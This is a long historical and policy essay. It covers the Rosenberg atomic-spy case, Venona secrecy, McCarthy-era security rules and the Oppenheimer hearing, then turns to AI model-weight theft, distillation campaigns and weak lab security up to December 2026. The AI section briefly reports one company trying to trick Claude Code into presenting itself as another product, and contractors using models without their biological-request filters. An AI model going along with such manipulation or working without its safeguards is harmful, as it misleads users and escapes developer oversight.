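When the prosecution introduced a copy of Greenglass's bomb sketch, the Rosenbergs' lawyer, Emanuel Bloch, asked for more secrecy than the government had. He asked Kaufman to seal the sketch and clear the courtroom, hoping to show the jury that his clients cared about national security. Many observers thought this was a serious mistake, because it suggested that the sketch contained the secret of the bomb. The sketch remained sealed until 1966, when physicists who had worked at Los Alamos dismissed it as crude.

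The jury found all three defendants guilty on March 29, after eight hours of deliberation.

### The death sentences

On April 5 Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death. He called their crime "worse than murder", because a murderer kills only his victim. He said they had given Russia the bomb years before American scientists expected it to have one, and that in his opinion this had already caused the Korean War and more than 50,000 casualties. Sobell received thirty years and Greenglass fifteen. Prosecutors never charged Ruth Greenglass, though she had admitted to spying.

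Kaufman said he had not asked the prosecution to recommend a sentence because he wanted to bear the responsibility alone, but he had privately consulted the prosecutors, Justice Department officials and other judges. Hoover opposed executing Ethel. Jerome Frank, an appeals judge who later wrote the opinion upholding the convictions, advised Kaufman against the death penalty.

Kaufman was wrong about the couple's contribution to the Soviet bomb. That same month, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published a staff study that ranked Greenglass as the least useful of four atomic spies. The staff wrote that the Rosenbergs' spying had no direct connection with atomic energy except through Greenglass. Soviet files have since shown that Julius also recruited Russell McNutt, who supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge, but nobody at the trial knew this. Time's *SPIES*, headlined "Worse Than Murder"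 after Kaufman's speech, reported the committee's view that Greenglass was far less important than Fuchs, so readers that month could already see that the official ranking did not fit the sentences.

Kaufman's claim about Korea is harder to judge. If Soviet spies as a group saved the Soviet program 18 months, as the committee's staff estimated, without them the Soviet Union would not have had a tested bomb when North Korea invaded in June 1950. Having one may have made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion. But he had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China. Greenglass also contributed little to the bomb, because Fuchs and Theodore Hall had both supplied the implosion design.

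The Rosenbergs appealed for two years. The appeals court acknowledged that the convictions could not stand without Greenglass's testimony, but held that only the jury could decide whether to believe him. In June 1953 lawyers from outside the defense team raised a new argument based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which let a judge impose death for passing atomic secrets only if the jury recommended it. This jury had not. Judge Kaufman's opinion on a motion to reduce the sentences, *United States v. Rosenberg* (1953), dated the conspiracy from 1944 to 1950. Much of it therefore fell after the 1946 act took effect, although Greenglass's spying at Los Alamos came before.

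On June 17, Justice William O. Douglas halted the executions because he thought the argument was serious. The Supreme Court overruled him two days later by six votes to three, ruling that the 1946 act had not limited the older law. The Rosenbergs, who had two sons aged ten and six, died in the electric chair at Sing Sing prison in New York that evening.

The executions also hurt the United States abroad. The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, had warned Washington that many French people thought the couple guilty, but that the overwhelming majority of them still considered the death sentence unjustified. Communist parties campaigned hard for clemency, but Dillon's report suggests that American newspapers, which tended to treat the whole movement as communist propaganda, were mistaken, at least about France.

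### What later records show about Ethel

In 1995 the National Security Agency released decrypted Soviet cables that confirmed Julius's guilt. He had spied since 1941 and ran a group of engineers who mostly supplied secrets about radio and aviation. In 2008 Sobell admitted that he and Julius had both been spies, after denying it for almost sixty years.

The evidence about Ethel is more mixed, and the jury saw almost none of what historians now consider important.

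| Evidence about Ethel | When it originated | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cable saying that she and Julius recommended Ruth Greenglass | September 21, 1944 | 1995 |
| Soviet cable saying that she knew of Julius's work but "does not work" | November 27, 1944 | 1995 |
| Notes copied from Soviet intelligence files | 1940s; copied in the 1990s | 2009 |
| David Greenglass's grand jury testimony | August 1950 | 2015 |
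| Meredith Gardner's memorandum | August 22, 1950 | 2024 |
| The Greenglasses' story about the typing | Shortly before the trial | March 1951 |

The typing story was the main evidence against Ethel Rosenberg at the trial, and it was almost certainly false. Neither David nor Ruth Greenglass mentioned it when they first confessed. According to Kobrick, Ruth told it only shortly before the trial, when she still feared that prosecutors would charge her. David supported her story, but in 2001 he admitted lying to protect her.

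In 2015 a court released David Greenglass's grand jury testimony from August 1950, which the National Security Archive's *New Rosenberg Grand Jury Testimony Released!* (2015) summarizes. Prosecutors had asked whether Ethel, like Julius, had urged him to stay in the Army. He answered, "I never spoke to my sister about this at all." Lawyers and historians who discussed the transcript at its release thought the prosecutors had either encouraged false testimony or presented testimony they had reason to doubt.

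The historian Ronald Radosh once believed the couple innocent, but changed his mind after studying the government's files and still thinks Ethel Rosenberg was guilty. In *Grasping at Straws to Try to Exonerate Ethel Rosenberg*, he argues that Greenglass was trying to protect his sister in August 1950, so his silence about her proves little. He also notes that Greenglass told the same grand jury that Ethel had been present when Julius met a courier. The notes from Soviet files describe her as someone who "could be used independently" but whose poor health made it unwise to overwork her. According to the notes, Ethel stressed the need for caution when Julius and Ruth discussed telling David about the spying.

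The newest document is a handwritten memorandum by Meredith Gardner, the linguist who had reconstructed parts of the Soviet codebook. The Rosenbergs' sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in 2022 and made it public in September 2024. Gardner wrote, eleven days after Ethel's arrest, that Ethel knew what Julius was doing but, because of poor health, "did not engage in the work herself". The sons told the Associated Press (*Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War*) that this proved their mother was not a spy. The Rosenberg Fund for Children's *Recently Released Documents* also accuses Hoover of knowingly withholding Gardner's conclusion from Presidents Truman and Eisenhower. The brothers asked President Biden to declare the conviction wrongful, but he left office in January 2025 without doing so.

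Gardner's memorandum interprets the cable of November 27, 1944, which historians have been able to read since 1995, and offers no separate evidence about what Ethel had done. The Soviet officer's phrase "does not work" could refer to espionage or simply to a job. The Nation (2025) argues that Gardner plainly took it to mean espionage, and his wording supports this. The historian Mark Kramer told the Associated Press that the interpretation was debatable. The memorandum is better evidence about the government, whose leading expert on the cables thought she had not taken part. Prosecutors tried her on a capital charge seven months later, and it is not known whether Gardner's view ever reached them.

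The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Klehr and Kramer (2024), in *Despite Fresh Evidence, Ethel Rosenberg Is Still Guilty*, call the conviction fully justified but the death penalty excessive. Harvey Klehr accepts that Ethel Rosenberg may never have passed on classified information herself. Conspiracy law required only that she join the plan, and if she recommended her sister-in-law to Soviet intelligence, that probably counted as joining. The records therefore support the charge better than they support the prosecutors' case at trial, which relied on an invented story about a typewriter. They do not support the judge's description of her as a leading atomic spy.

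### The price of keeping the decrypts secret

The Army had discovered the spies but had no power to arrest them, since an old law barred the military from police work inside the United States. According to Hatch (2022), it shared the decrypts with the FBI on the condition that the FBI never reveal that anyone had read the messages or use them as evidence in court. Agents could follow the leads, but they needed other evidence for a trial.

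In February 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, reconsidered whether prosecutors could use the cables and advised against it. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes his report at length. Besides the need for secrecy, he worried that a judge would exclude the messages as hearsay and that the identifications would not survive a challenge. He cited the example of an agent called "Antenna." One early decrypt described Antenna as a 25-year-old Communist in New York who had taken a course at Cooper Union and worked for the Signal Corps, and another gave his wife's name as Ethel. The FBI suspected a man named Joseph Weichbrod, who matched on nearly every point, including the wife's name, until further investigation showed that Antenna was Julius Rosenberg.

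The Army imposed its condition years before Belmont wrote, and he gave secrecy as one of his reasons, so The Nation article goes too far in concluding that secrecy was a cover story for weak evidence. But Belmont's example shows that the cables alone could have led a jury to convict the wrong man. Soviet intelligence already knew that the Americans were reading its messages, so by 1950 the policy mainly kept the secret from Americans.

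Without the cables, prosecutors could convict a spy only if he confessed or someone who knew him talked. Fuchs, Gold and the Greenglasses all talked, but Theodore Hall did not. Hoover began pursuing him in April 1950, three months before Julius Rosenberg's arrest, according to Bunk's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. FBI agents questioned Hall and his friend and courier Saville Sax in March 1951, the month of the Rosenberg trial, and both denied everything. The government had no witness against Hall and never charged him, and he later had a long career as a biologist in England. Hall had given Moscow the implosion design, while Ethel Rosenberg had probably never handled an atomic secret. What happened to them depended on who had confessed and had little to do with how much harm they had done.

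The public had to judge the case without the best evidence for another four decades. Many on the American left concluded that the FBI had invented the whole story, a reasonable suspicion when the trial depended on accomplices trying to save themselves. In 1975 a lawsuit by the Rosenbergs' sons forced the government to begin releasing files that eventually totaled about 200,000 pages, but the argument continued. About 1,500 people attended a debate in New York in 1983, where both sides played tape recordings to accuse each other of misquoting witnesses. Releasing the cables would have shortened this argument, at least about Julius.

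Secrecy also made it harder to judge the wider claims about communists in government. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, whose work led to the release of the decrypted cables in 1995, notes that the American public heard nothing about them until the 1980s. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired it, believed that even Truman had not been told. A president who had read the cables would have known that wartime Soviet espionage had been extensive, and could have seen that many of the people Senator Joseph McCarthy accused did not appear in them.

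### McCarthy and what came before the spy news

McCarthy, a Republican from Wisconsin, spoke to a Republican women's club in Wheeling, West Virginia, on February 9, 1950, a week after Fuchs's arrest. He claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department, 205 of them according to local reports, and the speech made him famous. Its content does not suggest that Fuchs's arrest prompted it, despite the timing. The Republican Party had already arranged the speaking tour, and McCarthy borrowed passages from a speech about the Hiss case that Congressman Richard Nixon had given in January. According to the text he later read to the Senate, McCarthy told the Wheeling audience that communists in government were more dangerous than spies who sold the blueprints of a weapon, because they could shape policy.

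By then Americans had been arguing about communists in government for several years:

- On February 3, 1947, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that Bernard Baruch had told the Joint Committee that the Soviets had evidently obtained American atomic secrets. He had noticed that Soviet diplomats at the United Nations used phrases and asked questions that seemed to draw on classified information.
- In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all federal employees.
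- In the summer of 1948 Elizabeth Bentley and Whittaker Chambers, two former Soviet agents, testified to Congress about spies in the government. Chambers named Alger Hiss, a former State Department official.
- In October 1949 Mao Zedong proclaimed a communist government in China, and Republicans blamed the State Department for the defeat of the Nationalists.
- On January 21, 1950, a jury convicted Hiss of perjury for denying that he had passed documents to Chambers.

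Soviet espionage was already a partisan issue. CIA's *Venona* recounts that Republicans used the testimony of 1948 to accuse two Democratic presidents of being soft on communism, while Democrats dismissed it as hearsay. The FBI was also already monitoring people's politics. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s, found that the domestic intelligence work set up before the Second World War had continued after it.

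John Haynes and Harvey Klehr have argued that the decrypted cables helped bring about the loyalty program of 1947. The Nation's reviewers found no proof of this, and Truman apparently did not know about the decrypted cables, which counts against the claim. The Canadian spy case made public in 1946 and the Republican victory in that autumn's congressional elections are more plausible influences.

Few voters could say what harm Hiss had done by copying diplomatic papers from the 1930s, but they could understand that Fuchs had helped the Soviet Union build a bomb that might one day destroy their city. Fuchs's espionage became public four months after Americans learned of the Soviet bomb and less than two weeks after Hiss's conviction, so it made accusations like McCarthy's easier to believe. Judge Kaufman also connected espionage to the threat of attack when he described civil defense drills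 as evidence of the Rosenbergs' treachery.

The spy news probably made the campaign against communists harsher and longer, but did not start it. In July 1950, the Democratic majority on a Senate committee called McCarthy's charges a fraud. By then American troops were fighting in Korea, and the war did more than any spy case to make communism seem an immediate enemy.

### New laws and security rules

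Congress passed the Internal Security Act in September 1950, a month after Ethel Rosenberg's arrest. The act required Communist organizations to register with the government and disclose their officers and finances. It also created a board to decide which organizations the law covered, and allowed the President to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. Truman vetoed the bill, saying that expecting communists to register was about as practical as "requiring thieves to register with the sheriff". The House overrode the veto by a large majority the same day, and the Senate followed the next day.

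The registration rules came from a bill that Nixon and Karl Mundt had sponsored and the House had passed in 1948, before either the Soviet test or Fuchs's arrest. Other clauses, more relevant to the spy cases, gave prosecutors ten years to bring most espionage charges and tightened the law on mishandling defense information. Truman himself had asked for stronger espionage laws that August. If he and Congress had wanted only to respond to atomic spying, they could have passed those clauses alone.

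The rules for government employees changed in stages. In August 1950 Congress allowed the heads of sensitive departments to dismiss people as security risks. In September the AEC issued new procedures for contested clearances. In April 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal under his loyalty program to a reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty. Two years later President Eisenhower replaced the program with Executive Order 10450, which applied to the whole civil service and required every agency to find that employing a person was "clearly consistent" with national security.

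Under Eisenhower's order, officials had to consider drinking, drug use, mental illness and "sexual perversion" as well as political loyalty. Thousands of gay men and lesbians lost their jobs or were not hired. Supporters of the order argued that foreign agents could blackmail people who had something to hide. The cases of the atomic spies offered little support for this argument. According to the Joint Committee's staff, the spies acted mainly from political conviction, and Soviet officers later pressed small payments on them, partly to be able to blackmail them.

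### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case involved both the new security rules and the old quarrel over the hydrogen bomb. Before the war he had supported left-wing causes, and his brother, his wife and several friends had been Communists. In 1943 he told Army security officers a false story about a Soviet attempt to obtain information through one of those friends. The AEC knew about these matters when it reviewed his file in 1947 and left his clearance in place.

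In November 1953 William Borden, the Joint Committee's former staff director, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had no new evidence of spying and relied on Oppenheimer's known associations and his advice on nuclear weapons, including his opposition to a crash hydrogen bomb program. Eisenhower did not think the letter proved disloyalty, but he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information while the AEC investigated. Lewis Strauss, who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now the AEC's chairman.

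A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On June 29, the day before the clearance was due to expire, the AEC upheld the result by four votes to one, with Henry Smyth dissenting. It based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice about the bomb.

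The facts about Oppenheimer had hardly changed since 1947, but his enemies had become more powerful, and Fuchs had shown that a respected physicist at Los Alamos could be a spy. That made Borden's accusation easier to take seriously, though Borden might not have made it without the hydrogen bomb dispute. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision because the AEC had violated its own regulations.

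### Did the measures fit the losses?

The Joint Committee's staff described in 1951 how the wartime secrets had been lost. The British government had assured the Manhattan Project that Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May could be trusted, and the Americans had not asked what the assurance was based on. British officials had known since 1941 of a Gestapo report that called Fuchs a Communist but had no way to check it. The Army had kept the FBI out of screening the project's staff. The Army's own security officers had to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan, so they could not concentrate on the people who knew most. About 200,000 people worked on the project in the three countries, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviets a large amount of important information.

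*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that responsibility for catching spies was divided among several agencies, and that the project could not be choosy about talent during a world war. Investigators also missed clues after the war. The papers from the Canadian spy case included a notebook with Fuchs's name in it, but four years passed before his arrest.

The most relevant reform, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, came before the public heard of Fuchs. It required the FBI to investigate people before they received restricted data. The Joint Committee's staff knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States from mid-1946 onward. Some may have gone undetected, but the known losses had occurred during the war or in Britain, where Fuchs had gone on spying. An American loyalty program could do nothing about a spy at Harwell, but better checks on allied scientists could have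 helped, as could limits on how much any one person was able to learn.

Screening for communist ties was still a reasonable precaution for people with access to bomb secrets. All four spies in the committee's study had such ties or moved in communist circles. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and other soldiers remembered him praising the Soviet Union in loud political arguments. A basic inquiry might have kept him away from Los Alamos. Fuchs would have been harder to catch, because he avoided political conversation and followed the security rules with unusual care. Removing someone from his job also did not necessarily end his spying. After the Army dismissed Julius Rosenberg in 1945, the Soviets told him to lie low, but he was active again by 1946 or 1947.

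The same test made much less sense for clerks, teachers and diplomats who had no atomic secrets. The United States still had tens of thousands of Communists in 1951. Even if several hundred party members had helped Soviet intelligence over the years, most had not, so membership alone was weak evidence that someone was a spy.

Security measures could also drive away valuable people. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had advised the American military during the war. In June 1950 FBI agents asked him about a Communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He denied having been a member, but the government withdrew his clearance. When he decided to return to China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The immigration service ordered him deported, yet the government kept him in the country for five years, partly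 so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners.

Nobody produced evidence that Qian had spied. He later led China's missile program, which would have existed without him but lacked its most experienced engineer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that measures against spying can backfire when they drive scientists away, and Qian's case is the clearest example from these years.

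The Air Force treated another rocket engineer, Major Edward Hall, very differently. He was Theodore Hall's brother, and according to a later article in The Nation, Hoover wrote to the head of the Air Force's investigations office about him in January and March 1951. Edward Hall kept working on rockets and later directed the early development of Minuteman, an American nuclear missile.

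## Theft of AI models: what is known by December 2026

Historians can describe the atomic theft in detail because Fuchs confessed and Soviet files later confirmed much of what he had handed over. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In the nearest known cases, Chinese companies copied American models' answers on a large scale, and a Google engineer stole designs for AI data centers.

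### What weights give a thief

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the predictions are good. Further training rewards useful answers and teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The weights hold all the resulting abilities, which is why RAND, an American research institute, published a report in 2024 on what it would take to protect them.

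An AI company has other secrets too, and each has a different value to a thief.

| Secret | What it is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in a finished model | Run that model at once |
| Algorithms | Methods of designing and training models | Train better models for the same money |
| Training data | Text, images, exercises and graded answers | Train a similar model, given enough chips |
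| Staff know-how | Experience of what works and fails at full scale | Avoid expensive mistakes, mostly by hiring the people |

Weights are easy to copy once someone has access to them. Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes, has about a trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A company whose weights are stolen this way still has the originals and may not notice the theft.

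A thief with the weights and suitable chips could use the model without an account, fees or monitoring. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* describes a lawful case of the same advantage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to a Chinese open model to defend itself against a hack. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a company can run the model on its own machines and keep sensitive material in-house. A thief could do the same with a model whose weights had never been published. The thief's engineers could also study how the model works and train it further, including to answer requests that its developer had taught it to refuse.

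The number of chips a thief has limits how many people could use the stolen model. Running one copy of a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If those 13 could serve 500 people at a time, a million simultaneous users would need 26,000 chips. In a forum post, Banerjee argues that a state like Russia would not make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A government that wanted the model for its own hackers or weapons designers would need far fewer chips.

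The weights would also not be enough to train a successor. They result from training but do not include the data, the methods or the failed attempts. The thief could keep adjusting the stolen model, but training a new generation would require chips, data and experienced staff. This limit is weakening, because a model that is good at programming and research could help the thief's engineers with that work, though they would still need chips to run their experiments.

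### Weak security and no confirmed theft

In February 2026 Google's threat analysts reported more attempts to copy its models through ordinary access, but no direct attacks on frontier models (Mitchell, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, 2026). Other companies have had intrusions that did not reach the weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their products. OpenAI believed that he had no government ties and had not reached its algorithms or training data (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, 2024).

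A more serious case came to light in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had used its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about them, but it could not have stopped someone who had copied the weights from using the model.

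The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because the companies' defenses are not built to stop a capable state. RAND's 2024 report defined five levels of security for weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop government hackers, the threat that levels 4 and 5 address. RAND warned that if models improved quickly, adequate security would require much larger investments, starting immediately.

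Two and a half years later, on December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. She proposed isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). All of these measures could slow the companies' research, which helps explain why they have not done more.

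Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, so the exact rating is in dispute. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that the company had already conceded its weakness against states in an August risk report. The report described sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them.

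Besides weights, these companies' computers now hold research results worth stealing. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and communications. A thief could copy such results directly, or run a stolen model to try to find them again.

### Copying models through their answers

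A company can distill someone else's model without a break-in. It sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Just Security notes that the technique is well established and often legitimate. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

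OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of this early in 2026, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among others. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the accusation for the White House, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* describes.

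The most detailed public accusation came on September 8, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also wrote that the companies had used intermediaries to get around the American companies' ban on customers in China, and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

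The agencies also listed which models each company had copied and what it wanted from them. Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July. MiniMax had copied reasoning and programming skills for its M2 model, and had tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

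Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3. The list of models Moonshot allegedly copied includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. These look like careless mistakes in a long list and do not refute the central charge. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations months before, but the advisory does not independently confirm those accusations if the agencies relied on the companies' own records.

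The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of the total. Worked answers from a strong model teach a model much more per token than ordinary web pages do, especially about reasoning, so the copying may still have mattered a great deal, but it could not have replaced the rest of the training.

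*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. The next day, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that her reply did not address the allegations against each company.

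The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the charge had no basis in fact or law. It also defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. It had made both arguments together in July, when Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The comparison is weaker than the ministry suggested, because Chinese developers publish their models for others to use, while the American companies restrict access to theirs. But the ministry had a reasonable point that breaking a company's terms of use is a commercial dispute before it is a matter for security agencies.

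The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, and offered in the same statement to discuss AI with Washington. The accusation did not stop the planned talks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

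Even if every allegation is true, the six companies obtained only answers to their questions, not weights, and they still had to design and train their own models. A distilled model may lack abilities that nobody thought to ask about. The American companies could limit the loss by blocking accounts or, as the agencies recommended, subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers. Above all, a company can distill only a model that it can access, so a model that its developer uses only internally is safe from distillation, though its weights could still be stolen. The agencies said that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, but not that it had ordered them.

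### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information about the machines that train and run models. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer like Google's.

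A federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They did not have to show that the government had sent him or received anything from him.

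Ding took designs, which are useful only to someone who can manufacture or buy the chips and build the data center. A company that did so could eventually have trained frontier models, but it would have had no model to run in the meantime. Stolen weights would give a thief a model to run immediately, but not the machines to train the next one.

### How far ahead the American companies are

Analysts usually measure the lead as the time a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the best publicly available American ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's choice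 to publish its models is helping to close the gap.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that only copied, since the model it copies has to exist first. The claim is less convincing for companies that also do their own research, and the advisory does not establish how much of their progress comes from copying and how much from research.

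Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, called Model 2, and said it had no current plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less confident than before in its judgment of the risks, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI was then delaying its Astra model because it might be used in cyberattacks, but has since released it.

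In November the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Outsiders cannot measure how much this adds to the American lead over Chinese companies. If an American company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finished and immediately released a matching model seven months later, the real gap would be ten months. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the gap smaller.

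A thief who took the weights of an unreleased model would immediately erase this lead, at least in the model it could run. It would then fall behind again as the American company trained new models, unless it could train its own or steal again.

### How a theft could become public

A company whose weights are stolen might be the first to know, but it has good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement would alarm customers and investors, expose its weak security and perhaps warn the thief that investigators were looking. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 forum breach that April but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be acting alone. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later. The company might also be slow to notice a theft. Anthropic learned of the contractors' unauthorized access to its models from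 an outside tip, several weeks after the access began.

The law does little to force a public announcement of a theft. SB 53, a California law of 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A June policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) used a broader definition that would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights, even if no harm followed. Such a rule would make it harder for a company to hide a theft from the government, but officials could still keep it secret.

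Intelligence agencies could also discover a theft by watching the thief, perhaps before the company noticed. They would have to weigh a public warning against the risk of exposing how they knew, and the White House would consider its relations with the country responsible. The September advisory came out nearly two years after the first copying it describes and shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The agencies could describe distillation without revealing much about their methods, since the American companies had seen the requests arrive. They might find it harder to publish evidence that a foreign government was running a stolen model on its own computers.

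An indictment would give the public the most reliable account, because prosecutors have to describe specific acts and be ready to prove them. The Justice Department decides when to indict, and it needs evidence it is willing to show in court. In Ding's case, 22 months passed between the first copying and the indictment. He lived in California, where the FBI could search his home. If hackers working abroad for a foreign government stole weights, prosecutors could charge them by name but would probably never try them.

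Neither companies nor governments can control leaks. Reuters learned of the State Department's cable on distillation by seeing a copy, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that the public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026 from leaked company documents, which warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks. Company engineers, lawyers, board members and officials from several agencies would soon know about a major theft, and any of them could talk to a reporter. The first public account might therefore be incomplete, and officials might be unable to correct it without revealing secrets.

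The thief could also reveal the theft by releasing the model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with claims of world-class performance, Americans soon accused it of copying their models. A surprisingly good model justifies suspicion but doesn't prove theft, because distillation or honest research could explain it. If the thief published the weights, the original developer could compare them with its own, and a close match would be very strong evidence even after some further training. A government that wanted the model for espionage or weapons research would have no reason to publish it, so the thefts that would most worry other governments are the least likely to be exposed this way.

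## Where the comparison with stolen AI weights holds and where it fails

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare the arrival of advanced AI with that of the atomic bomb. Writers concerned about theft have used the comparison to argue for quite different policies.

### Lessons people have drawn

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the theft of AI weights to the theft of atomic bombs in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He wrote that a finished model is just a large file that a spy can steal, and asked readers to imagine the Nazis getting "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb" made at Los Alamos. He wanted data centers with no outside connections, researchers working in rooms built for secret material, and close vetting and monitoring of staff. He doubted that companies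 could keep out determined Chinese spies without the government's help.

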